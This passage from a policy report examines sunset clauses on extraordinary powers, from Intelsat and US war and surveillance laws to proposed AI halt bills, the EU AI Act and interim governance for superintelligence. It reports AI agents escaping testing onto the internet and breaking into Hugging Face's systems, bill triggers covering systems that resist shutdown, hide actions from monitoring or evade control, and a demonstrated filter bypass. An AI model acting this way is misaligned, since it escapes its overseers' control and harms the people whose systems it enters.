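| US voting share | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | At most 50% | At most 40% |
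| Management | Comsat | A single manager, with more international participation | Comsat until 1979, then Intelsat itself |
| Assembly of all members | None | Annual meeting; decisions need a majority of members with two-thirds of investment | One vote for each country |
| Separate satellite systems | Regional systems not allowed | Domestic systems, subject to conditions | Regional systems possible under a set procedure |

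The United States could have held on to the interim terms, but it agreed to this partly because it had already obtained what it most wanted. Forethought argues that the American government cared chiefly about early decisions, above all the choice of satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above the same point on the equator. These satellites needed cheaper ground stations than AT&T's design did and suited poorer countries better. By 1969 the system covered every inhabited continent, and a smaller American vote could not undo that.

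The United States also needed the other members because they had to build or permit the ground stations, and because radio frequencies were allocated by an international body in which each country had one vote. Any government could leave Intelsat on three months' notice. By the time of the talks there were about 69 members. Abbott Washburn, who negotiated for the United States, told the COMSAT History Project that the other members wanted an international organisation, not one dominated by the Americans. Refusing would have damaged the goodwill that the United States had set up Intelsat to win.

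The loss was also smaller than it looks from the voting figures alone. The United States remained the largest member, and European governments needed American rockets to launch separate satellites because Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. In correspondence published by the U.S. State Department, an American official gave a European minister preliminary assurances about what the US government would do if Intelsat's assembly objected to a separate satellite system. Delegations still disagreed about whether a proposal that won less than two-thirds of the vote would count as rejected. Above all, giving up control of a communications network did not threaten the US government's hold on power at home.

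## Do expiry dates shorten the life of extraordinary powers or prolong it?

Judging a sunset clause means guessing what would have happened without it. With no expiry date, a power that a legislature renewed for twenty years might have lasted even longer, or the legislature might never have created it.

Two American legal writers disagree. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that Congress should put an expiry date on every national security power, because a president can otherwise keep the power almost indefinitely. Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that expiry dates meant to prevent lasting mistakes instead help excessive powers to pass and then fail to remove them.

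Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in whether they lapse or continue if the legislature does nothing. He thinks this difference matters a great deal because passing any legislation takes so much time and effort.

### Who has to act

Lauenroth thinks national security powers last for four reasons. Courts seldom rule on them, members of Congress avoid votes that could later embarrass them, presidents veto limits on their own authority, and secrecy hides how officials use the powers. He says an expiry date does nothing about the courts but helps with the other three problems.

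An expiry date lets a majority in either chamber of Congress end a power by refusing to renew it, so Congress no longer has to override a veto. Congress can also attach conditions to a renewal. Lauenroth imagines a president who wants to keep a war authorisation and receives a renewal that excludes Iran. Because a president cannot veto part of a bill, he has to accept the exclusion or lose the whole authorisation.

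Gersen recounts that in the First Congress's debate on import duties, Elbridge Gerry warned that without an expiry date, the president or a single chamber could block a repeal. Congress adopted the expiry date that James Madison had proposed.

Lauenroth is right on this point. Donald Trump kept his border emergency in 2019 even though both chambers of Congress voted to end it, but he lost his Section 122 tariffs in 2026 because he needed a vote to keep them.

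### The war authorisations of 2001 and 2002

Lauenroth's main evidence comes from two powers that had no expiry date. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised force against those who had planned, committed or aided the attacks, or harboured those who did. It had rejected a broader text from President George W. Bush that would have covered any future terrorism or aggression against the United States. Members thought this limit was enough, and John Conyers told the House that Congress could give the president more or less authority later. Barbara Lee was the only member of the House to vote against the authorisation.

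Presidents have cited the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force nearly forty times, for operations in countries including Yemen, Somalia, Libya and Niger. They read it as covering forces "associated" with Al Qaeda, and in 2014 Barack Obama applied it to Islamic State, although scholars broadly agreed that it did not cover the group. The campaign against Islamic State was popular, but congressional leaders chose not to hold a vote on it, so members could share the credit and avoid the blame.

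The second authorisation, of October 2002, was for the war in Iraq. In 2020 the Trump administration cited it to justify killing an Iranian general, Qassem Soleimani. Congress passed a resolution against unauthorised hostilities with Iran, by 55 votes to 45 in the Senate and 227 to 186 in the House, but Trump vetoed it. In 2021 the House voted by 268 to 161 to repeal the authorisation, with President Biden's support, but the Senate never took the bill up. Congress repealed it in December 2025, more than 22 years after the Iraqi government it was aimed at had fallen. Lauenroth points out that if the authorisation had been due to expire, the same votes would have been enough to end it.

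Lauenroth assumes that members would have voted the same way with an expiry date approaching, but some might not have. The assumption is safer for 2021, when the president supported repeal and the House majority for it was large enough to survive some members changing their minds. He expects that Congress would have renewed the 2001 authorisation, because the war in Afghanistan and every operation against Al Qaeda depended on it. Members would also have faced pressure to add Islamic State. In that case, an expiry date would have made the law more accurate, and perhaps narrower in other respects, but would not have ended the authorisation sooner.

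Lauenroth is more persuasive when he argues that a time limit is harder to stretch than a limit on what a power may be used for. Officials can reinterpret a word such as "aided" or "relevant", as they did with Americans' telephone records, but they cannot easily dispute that a date has passed.

Human Rights First's *Myth v. Fact*, an advocacy group's defence of sunset clauses, counts ten earlier war authorisations with expiry dates, almost a third of the total. They include authorisations limited to 18 months for Lebanon in 1983 and about five months for Somalia in 1993. Both missions ended by their deadlines, but American deaths had already turned opinion against them. Ronald Reagan withdrew the marines from Beirut in February 1984, more than a year before his authority would have expired.

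### Whether the deadline produces a review

The US Constitution does not let Congress fund the army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this rule in the *Federalist Papers* because it would make legislators reconsider the army at least every two years and vote in front of their constituents. If the majority went too far, the opposition would alert the public. Finn also supports sunset clauses because they prompt deliberation. According to Lauenroth's summary of Finn's argument, the deadline draws the executive into the debate because officials who want to keep a power have to explain why.

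Hamilton's own example supports only part of his argument. The two-year limit on army funding has given Congress regular control over the army's size and use, but it has never ended the army. In 1877 a dispute over the use of troops in the South left the army without funds and its soldiers unpaid for several months, until Congress provided the money. Gersen finds Hamilton's argument plausible but unproven. A coalition behind a bad policy may find it harder to win repeatedly than once, but lawmakers may also pass a temporary law more readily and review it less carefully each time.

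Lauenroth cites the Section 702 renewal of 2023 and 2024 as evidence of better deliberation. Officials declassified what he calls unprecedented numbers of court opinions, internal rules and assessments of the FBI's searches. He also searched Lawfare, a website on national security law, for articles with "Section 702" in the title. He found five from 2018, the year of the previous renewal, and 27 from 2023.

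These figures show that specialists paid attention, although the FBI's abuses would have attracted some of it anyway. Officials trying to win a renewal also chose what to declassify, and they have been less forthcoming at other times. According to FindLaw's *The Important but Flawed USA Patriot Act*, Senator Jon Kyl released a file before the Patriot Act's first deadline showing that the Justice Department had not supplied a comprehensive report on the expiring provisions, despite requests. Kysar (2011) doubts more generally that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information.

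The 2015 reform of Section 215 needed both Snowden's leak and an expiry date. An essay on Just Security concluded from it that "sunsets require sunshine". Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* argues that without the expiry date, Congress might have left the telephone records programme intact.

Berman argues that reviews disappoint because advocates of sunset clauses make inaccurate assumptions about how the world will change before the deadline and underestimate the president's influence over counter-terrorism policy. Legislators may not return to the law in the calmer mood that was hoped for, because the threat may persist or a new attack may come just before the vote, as it did in Nice. *Transplantation*, a study of counter-terrorism law, describes the growth of such laws as a spiral, not a pendulum, and adds that legislators who want to let a power lapse have to show that the threat no longer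 exists. Opponents of a power may therefore still have to make the political case for ending it, even though the default rule puts the legal burden on its supporters.

Congress also misses deadlines in less frightening areas. R Street Institute's *Meet your unauthorized federal government* quotes Kevin Kosar, a former congressional analyst, who says Congress cut back on permanent authorisations to make itself review federal programmes and "just failed at it". Congress still funds many programmes whose authorisations have expired.

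Lauenroth's evidence on reforms is also weaker than it looks. The Section 702 renewals of 2018 and 2024 added privacy rules and passed with just under two-thirds of the vote in both chambers, so he infers that the rules, as a separate bill, might not have survived a veto. But many members who voted no wanted stricter rules and might have supported such a bill. Deadlines can also help supporters of surveillance, who used the 2024 renewal to widen collection.

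### Whether a date helps a strong power to pass

Berman's paradox depends on what legislators would have done without the option of an expiry date. As Lauenroth summarises her argument, a date leads them to ask how to deal with an immediate risk instead of how to balance security and liberty over the long term. They can tell themselves that they will correct any excess at renewal, but by then people are using the power and defending it.

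Lauenroth replies that Berman mistakes correlation for cause. Legislators overreact after attacks, and some add an expiry date because they suspect they are overreacting. The two war authorisations had no expiry date and still caused serious problems. This shows that Congress can overreach without a sunset clause, but Berman needs only the weaker claim that an expiry date makes overreach more likely.

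The Patriot Act is a poor example for her argument. The Senate passed its own version 96 to 1 with no expiry date for the surveillance powers, so a very similar law would probably have passed anyway. The renewal of Section 702 in April 2024 is a better example, because House leaders won over reluctant members by cutting the extension from five years to two. A sunset clause therefore seems most likely to change the outcome when the vote is close, which it usually isn't in the weeks after an attack.

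Expiry dates on some of a law's powers may also reassure people about the rest, by making the whole law seem temporary. CDT's *PATRIOT Act Sunsets* (2004) pointed out that only 16 of the Act's more than 150 provisions were due to expire. Those 16 included some uncontroversial provisions and left out some of the most controversial.

Adrian Vermeule, a legal scholar, disputes the assumption, shared by Berman and Lauenroth, that legislatures systematically give away too much in an emergency. His cases are the 2001 war authorisation, the Patriot Act and Britain's Terrorism Act 2006. Congress rejected Bush's broader draft of the war authorisation, and the House of Commons rejected 90 days' detention before settling on 28. If legislators can narrow a power in this way, they risk giving up too much when they accept an expiry date instead.

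Renewal can make a power legally stronger. After Snowden's disclosures, the US government argued in court that Congress had approved the bulk collection of telephone records by renewing Section 215. The surveillance court accepted this argument in 2013, but a federal appeals court rejected it in 2015 because many members of Congress had not known about the programme. The argument would have been much harder to answer if Congress had renewed the section after an open debate.

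### An illustrative calculation

The disagreement depends on how long each term is and how likely renewal is. Suppose a law has a term of T years and each renewal succeeds with the same probability, r. The law is certain to last one term, and it lasts a second with probability r, a third with probability r², and so on. Its expected life is therefore T(1 + r + r² + …) = T/(1 − r) years.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a permanent version of some power would pass with probability 0.4 and last 50 years on average. Its expected time in force is 0.4 × 50 = 20 years. A four-year version would pass with probability 0.9, because the expiry date reassures opponents. If each four-year renewal also succeeds with probability 0.9, the law lasts 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 years on average once passed. Its expected time in force is therefore 0.9 × 40 = 36 years, almost twice that of the permanent version.

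| Probability of each renewal (r) | Average life if the four-year law passes | Expected years, allowing for the chance that it fails to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 7.2 |
| 0.7 | 13.3 | 12 |
| 0.82 | 22.2 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 72 |
| 0.99 | 400 | 360 |

If r is the chance of renewal at each expiry, the four-year and permanent versions have the same expected time in force at r = 0.82, counting each version's chance of passing. At r = 0.9, the expiry date shortens the power's average life once enacted from 50 years to 40. It still increases the expected time in force overall, but only because it more than doubles the chance of passage. Above 0.92, the four-year law lasts longer on average than the permanent one even if both pass.

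The result depends just as much on the assumed 0.4 probability that the permanent version passes. If Lauenroth is right that legislatures overreact with or without a date, that probability might also be 0.9. The permanent version would then have 45 expected years, and adding a date would shorten the power's expected life. With r at 0.9, a date does this whenever the permanent version has more than a 72% chance of passing. So Berman's argument is strongest for a power that legislators would probably have refused to grant permanently and will almost always renew.

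As r, the probability of renewal, approaches 1, the power's expected life grows without limit. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the expected life, and at 0.99 it reaches 400 years. If the holder of the power controls its renewal, r is close to 1, and the expiry date mainly helps get the power enacted.

The sixteen extensions of American surveillance powers suggest that a renewal probability of 0.9 is close to realistic, although most were short stopgaps, which are easier to pass than a full term. Other kinds of law have been renewed less reliably. Gersen mentions the ten-year ban on certain assault weapons, which Congress let expire in 2004, and the independent counsel law, which lapsed after several renewals. Both had powerful opponents, and the independent counsel law restrained the executive, so its expiry removed a limit on the government.

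The model also treats r, the chance of renewal, as fixed, but renewal may become more likely as officials and legislators get used to a power, or less likely after a scandal. A shorter term may also make renewal easier, as in April 2024. According to *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, renewal depends less on the temporary measure than on the permanent policy that would apply without it, and on whether a few key legislators can accept that policy. The same power could therefore have a high r in a country with no other way to meet the danger and a low r where ordinary law is adequate.

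The model also leaves out changes made to a power at renewal, the return of expired powers, as happened in Canada, and savings clauses, which can keep an expired power going for years. It counts every year equally, although a power may be worth having during a crisis and harmful long afterwards. Durations would also vary widely around the average. With r at 0.9, just over half of the four-year laws would end within 28 years, but about one in eight would last more than 80.

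### Jefferson and Madison

In a letter from Paris in September 1789, Jefferson asked Madison whether one generation has the right to bind another. He thought not, because the earth belongs to the living. From mortality tables he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in a little under 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and law expired after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer was "an act of force and not of right".

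Jefferson anticipated the objection that people could simply repeal a law they disliked. He answered that repeal was not equivalent to expiry, because factions, bribery and unequal representation could prevent a majority from repealing the law. His argument resembles Lauenroth's, except that Jefferson applied it to every law.

Madison replied in February 1790 that the plan would cause great harm. Most property rights depended on law, he argued, so they would lapse unless the legislature renewed the laws in time. Property would lose value as each deadline approached, and those who wanted to revive the old rules would fight those who wanted to rewrite them. The uncertainty would discourage steady work and favour the shrewdest speculators. Madison also saw no clear point at which one generation ends and the next begins. He preferred to assume that people consent to existing laws unless they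 object, so that laws stay in force by default.

Gersen thinks Madison's argument about generations was clearly right but his argument about instability was weaker. Madison had proposed an expiry date for the import duties a few months before Jefferson wrote, so he did not object to expiry dates on particular laws.

The costs he described also apply less directly to emergency powers, because few people arrange their property or work around them. The modern worry is that the government will be unable to respond to a threat. Carrie Cordero, a security lawyer quoted in *Homeland Security Tools at Risk as Congress Ducks To-Do List* (Gilmer, 2023), says sunset clauses can usefully force oversight but may leave a department unable to do its job. Lauenroth accepts that gridlock could interrupt an important power and defends the risk as a consequence of majority rule. But by his own account a minority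 can cause the lapse, through a tied vote in the House or a filibuster in the Senate.

Legislators are more likely to renew extraordinary powers the more dangerous they think a lapse would be, so an expiry date is least likely to end the powers they are most afraid to lose.

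## Which government powers over AI have been given or offered an expiry date?

Several bills before the US Congress would put expiry dates on government powers over AI, but only the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would limit how long an official can keep a company from using its own model. Governments already hold other powers with looser time limits or none. In the European Union, the Commission's five-year mandate to amend parts of the AI Act renews automatically unless someone objects. In June 2026, a US government order led the developer Anthropic to take two models offline. The government has not published the order, so the public cannot tell whether it had an end date.

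### Emergency orders to halt a model

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two days later, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bipartisan bills that would let a cabinet secretary halt a model.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, gives this power to the secretary of homeland security. The secretary could use it after a "covered incident" outside structured testing. An incident is covered if a large AI system interferes with an instruction to shut it down, hides its abilities or actions from monitoring, or pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. It is also covered if the system's unintended conduct causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. As Anadolu Agency pointed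 out, the Hugging Face break-in began in a test, so it might not have triggered the power.

An order must be proportionate to the incident. It could block some users or shut the system down, and a company that defied it would face fines of up to $20 million a day. But the bill sets no time limit on an order and no procedure for lifting one. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request fails if the secretary does not answer within five days. The company also has 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. If it fixed the fault after these deadlines, it would have to rely on the secretary to withdraw the order or find a way to challenge it in court under another law.

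The wording of the trigger adds to the problem because the secretary has to determine that an incident has occurred, which remains true however safe the system later becomes. The secretary would also update by regulation every year which companies and systems the law covers, and so could widen the power without asking Congress.

The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, gives a similar power to the secretary of commerce. Its trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk", which, unlike a past incident, can end. The term means a present or impending danger that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

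The secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the halt, the secretary must issue a final order, supported by written findings of fact, before the provisional order lapses. A final order lapses after 90 days, but the secretary can renew it as often as necessary, for up to 90 days at a time, by making a new finding on the current facts. Suspending a model for a year would require a provisional order, a final order and at least three renewals.

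These deadlines alone could end a halt. A company has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. If the company applies on day 10 and the secretary decides on day 40, only five days remain to issue the final order. If the secretary doesn't issue it in time, the halt ends, and the bill forbids a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. The commerce secretary therefore could not restart a halt by letting it lapse for a day or so, as Egypt's president could with his state of emergency.

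However, the commerce secretary could renew an order without anyone else's agreement. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days but would not vote on it. A president can also renew an emergency under the National Emergencies Act without anyone else's agreement, but renewal would be harder for the secretary, who would have to state the facts behind it and could be challenged in court by the company. The secretary would also have to lift an order once the risk had passed or the company had met its conditions, and would have 14 days to answer a company's application to lift it.

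How much this would restrain a determined secretary depends largely on the courts. A judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and judges may well defer to officials who cite secret evidence of a catastrophic danger. Except on constitutional grounds, the courts could not review a provisional order until a final order had followed it. A company could therefore lose the use of a model for 45 days under an order that no judge had examined. As with the Section 122 tariffs, a short time limit can leave too little time for a legal challenge.

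To prevent officials from substituting other powers, the bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise such a restriction only if it expressly referred to this one, and companies could sue to block anything else. Section 122 has no such clause, and the Trump administration replaced its Section 122 tariffs with tariffs under another section in the same minute that they expired.

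Whether the clause applies depends on the government's reasons, though. Officials could restrict the same model to keep it away from foreign users, then deny that catastrophic risk played a substantial part in the decision. The clause also conflicts with the AI Kill Switch Act, which does not mention it. If Congress passed both bills as drafted, the homeland security secretary's open-ended orders might be valid only when they were based on a past incident, not a continuing danger.

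The FRONTIER Act's time limits apply to each order the commerce secretary issues, not to the secretary's authority to issue orders. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no expiry date for the Act itself. Congress would never have to reconsider whether the secretary should have this power, even if individual halts ended on time.

### Programmes with an end date

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed a conventional sunset clause. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would set up a Department of Energy programme to test AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The programme would end seven years after the bill became law "unless renewed by Congress". Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights (the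 numbers that make up a trained model). Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

Seven years is a long term in AI. OpenAI had only just released its first GPT model seven years before the senators introduced their bill.

The sunset clause ends only the testing programme. The duty to take part and the ban on deployment are in a separate section with no end date. If Congress let the programme lapse, the law, read literally, would bar developers from deploying anything until they took part in a programme that no longer existed, though a court would probably decide that the ban no longer had anything to apply to. The bill also does not require the department to return or delete the code and weights it has collected, so the government could keep copies of the most advanced models after its authority to demand them had ended.

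Hawley and Blumenthal intend a permanent system to follow. Within 360 days the energy secretary must send Congress a plan for lasting federal oversight, based on the test results, and update it every year. The programme must also develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation, if superintelligence seems likely to arise. By the expiry date, Congress would have years of evidence about the systems it was regulating, which comes much closer to Finn's standard of informed deliberation than most of the British renewal debates did. However, much of the evidence would come from the department whose programme was up for renewal, and some of the testing would be classified.

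The *SANDBOX Act* (2025), proposed by the Republican senator Ted Cruz, would let a White House office waive or modify federal regulations for companies that wanted to try out AI products. According to the law firm Steptoe, in *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI*, each waiver would last two years and could be renewed for a total of up to ten years. The programme would end 12 years after the Act passed unless Congress renewed it. The bill tracker LegisLetter, in *S. 2750*, counts the 12 years from the start of the programme, which could be up to a year after the Act passed.

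When these waivers expire, ordinary regulation applies again. Companies would gain from a renewal, and the people the regulations protect would gain from expiry. The government itself usually wanted to extend the surveillance and detention laws. With waivers, firms that had spent ten years building products around one might press the government to extend it. Madison's warning to Jefferson about property that depends on expiring laws applies to such firms.

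### Pauses that end on a condition

The bill from Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans to the department before building advanced systems and get its approval before releasing them to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who evaded the pause or the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

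The president would normally choose the department's head and Congress would have to fund it, so either could affect how long the pause lasted. A president who wanted AI development to resume could appoint someone quickly and press for lenient rules. The pause would continue if the Senate refused to confirm the nominee or Congress provided no money. The condition gives opponents of advanced AI a reason to obstruct the department, even though they asked for it.

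Sanders's earlier *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause that would keep the moratorium in place until such a law "expressly terminates" it. This condition adds almost nothing, because Congress could also end a permanent ban by passing a law.

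| Bill | Power | Trigger | Duration | Who may extend it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary restricts or shuts down a system | A "covered incident" has occurred | No limit | No extension needed | Reconsideration by the secretary, or a court |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary suspends or restricts a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then 90 | The secretary, by up to 90 days at a time | Expiry, withdrawal by the secretary, or a court |
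| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department tests systems; no deployment without taking part | Training above 10²⁶ operations | 7 years | Congress | Expiry of the programme |
| SANDBOX Act | White House office waives federal rules | An application | 2 years for a waiver, 10 at most; 12 for the programme | Congress, for the programme | Expiry |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Pause on advanced AI development | Enactment | No date | Continues by default | A working department with safety rules |
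| Data Center Moratorium Act | Halt to new AI data centres | Enactment | No date | Continues by default | A new law that expressly ends it |

Most of these bills have no recorded action since their introduction. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed that bill, H.R. 9925, as still in committee in September. The Senate sent the Hawley–Blumenthal and Cruz bills to its Commerce Committee in September 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* recorded no further action on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill by June 2026. Sanders and Casar's bill had no number when they unveiled it on 23 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

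Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Donald Trump has resisted broad federal oversight of AI and could veto the stricter proposals.

### Dates on powers already in force

Article 97 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend parts of the law without going through the full legislative process. For example, the Commission can change the list of uses that count as high-risk, or the computing threshold above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. This power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically for further five-year periods unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects at least three months before a period ends. The first deadline for objecting is around the start of May 2029.

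This tacit extension favours the Commission if Parliament and the Council do nothing. It is less worrying than it would be for most emergency powers, because either institution can also revoke the power at any time or block an individual amendment. The Commission must report on its use of the power nine months before each period ends.

The five-year term does not cover the Commission's most forceful power over AI developers. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The article sets no expiry date for that power and no maximum length for a restriction.

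In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 began as a temporary law for the Korean War. It lets the president collect information from industry and direct private companies to put government orders first. Congress has extended it more than fifty times. The 2018 extension kept most of the Act in force until 30 September 2025, while a few parts, including the review of foreign investment, have no expiry date.

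The Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, while the United States prepared for and fought the Gulf War. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush issued an executive order that used other statutes to give priority to orders for military supplies, which let him do much of what the Act had allowed.

The Defense Production Act has an expiry date, which Congress has extended for decades to secure military supplies. In October 2023 Joe Biden used the Act to make companies report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful AI models. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so the reporting duty ended because the president changed, not because the Act expired. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully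 autonomous weapons.

### The June 2026 directive

The US government has also stopped an AI model without any law written for that purpose, as the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) describes in *The Law of Stop*. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use, but it had filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

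On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to both models, including access by Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the filters. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules.

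Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method. The government allowed access to return in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

That was shorter than the maximum term of any order under the FRONTIER Act, but nothing on the public record required the government to lift the directive then. Perez notes that the directive remains unpublished and that the government has not stated its legal basis. Outsiders therefore do not know whether it had an expiry date, which conditions Anthropic had to meet, or whether officials could have extended it indefinitely. An executive order on AI signed a week earlier did not provide the legal authority, and its text explicitly stated that it did not authorise compulsory approval of new models.

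If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, Anthropic could have sued, arguing that the government was really acting against a catastrophic risk and so had to use the Act's time-limited orders. The government could have answered that it was controlling exports, and the outcome would have depended on a document that the public has not seen.

Export controls were once based on a law with an expiry date. The Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed in August 2001, and President George W. Bush declared an emergency under IEEPA to keep its regulations in force. Presidents renewed that emergency every year, and it had been in place for 17 years when Congress passed a permanent export-control law in 2018.

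Governments can also restrain AI companies without issuing an order. Later in June 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It did so under protest, although Perez found that the government's leverage rested on voluntary agreements. A sunset clause cannot end this kind of pressure, because it involves no legal power that could expire.

### What existing rules omit about restarting

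Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI systems. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or something similar, but it rarely specifies who may use it and when. According to Perez, existing rules almost entirely neglect the kind of staged return that Anthropic's models went through, which depended on evidence that the new filter worked.

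If a government's emergency power has no rule on restarting, a halt continues until the official who ordered it decides otherwise, which is much the same effect as having no expiry date. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by requiring the secretary to state in each order the conditions for lifting it. A company would then know from the first day what it had to fix, but the secretary would still choose the conditions and could make them very hard to meet.

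Perez worries more about systems that nobody stops. He had two language models from different laboratories classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and they found no stop in about 80% of them. Cases that involved AI agents or physical harm mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system, while cases of informational, economic and social harm mostly lacked the legal or institutional authority. He therefore proposes new emergency powers to interrupt AI at the infrastructure level and a duty on companies to keep their systems stoppable.

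His incidents cover many kinds of AI harm, so they are weak evidence of how a government would treat the most advanced models. In June 2026, officials acted three days after a release. But the incidents show a drawback of strict time limits that is often hard to see in the history of surveillance and detention laws. If an order to halt an AI system expires before anyone has repaired the fault, the company may be free to switch it back on.

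## What temporary arrangements have been proposed for the arrival of superintelligence?

Writers who expect superintelligence have proposed laws that end after about 20 years, an interim treaty for building AGI, a caretaker AI with a 200-year term, and a pause for moral reflection that could last centuries or far longer. A draft treaty to halt work on superintelligence has no end date because its drafters think nobody can say how long the danger will last. No government has adopted any of these proposals, and some of the writers describe their own as rough sketches.

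### Laws that end after 20 years or a set amount of computation

MacAskill argues in his 2025 essay for Forethought that every major new law or institution should state that it must be reauthorised after a set period, an approach he calls "explicitly temporary commitments". He proposes this because AGI could make it possible to bind people indefinitely. Even a law that nobody repeals can fall out of use as its human enforcers retire, die or change their minds, but AI systems might apply its text for as long as they kept running.

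He finds the idea most compelling where nobody yet knows what the right decision is. His examples are the rights of AI systems, the use of resources in space, and possibly the governance of a project to build AGI. He cites Jefferson's 19 years and Intelsat's interim agreements in support, and warns that he has not vetted the essay's suggestions in depth.

The period could be measured in calendar time, such as 20 years, or in what he calls "subjective" time, so that a law would end after a certain amount of computation. If AI systems did most of the world's thinking, 20 calendar years might contain far more change than the legislature had in mind. For example, a law could last until the world has done as much computing as it would do in 20 years at today's rate. If the rate doubles every year, the total after t years is (2^t − 1)/ln 2 times today's annual amount, which reaches 20 after about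 3.9 years, when the law would expire. If the rate doubles every six months, it would expire after about 2.4 years.

MacAskill does not specify whose computation would count or who would measure it. A government or company that owned most of the data centres could bring the date forward by running more computation, or delay it by under-reporting. A calendar date is a poorer guide to how much has changed, but anyone can check it.

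Expiry dates are awkward for laws that grant rights. If a law protecting AI systems lapsed because the legislature was deadlocked, the systems would lose their protection, and companies that wanted to use them more freely would benefit from the deadlock. By contrast, the expiry of the surveillance and detention laws took authority away from the government and left the people it had targeted better protected.

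### An interim treaty for building AGI

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar apply the idea of a time limit to the first project to build AGI. They argue, as MacAskill did in his 2025 essay, that the project's board could end up controlling the world, making the project an unplanned world government. With superintelligence, the project might be able to raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that this is speculative.

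How likely an AI project is to end up ruling the world depends on how fast AI improves, for how long, and how much the project needs outsiders. A private company is the least likely to do so, because its own government could seize it first. A project run by several governments would be somewhat harder to resist than one run by a single government, since it would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain and would face fewer potential enemies. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer several governments, which they hope would be less dangerous because the others could oppose one that became authoritarian.

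One proposal is to make the project's governance explicitly interim, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a certain number of years. Its two proponents argue that people would design a world government badly now, and would do better after more thought and with help from AGI and superintelligence. They hold this view weakly. They claim only that the chance of a world government makes a time limit more desirable than it would otherwise be, and they leave other considerations aside.

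The proposed voting rules would fix each country's share of the votes in advance, so that no country could gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. The paper acknowledges that fixed shares could become very disproportionate as populations changed. A renegotiation date would also give members a chance to correct them.

MacAskill has also drafted a treaty for such a project, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He presents it as work in progress from a line of research he does not plan to continue, and expects many of the details to be wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members could not use more than 10²⁷ computing operations to train a model without the project's approval.

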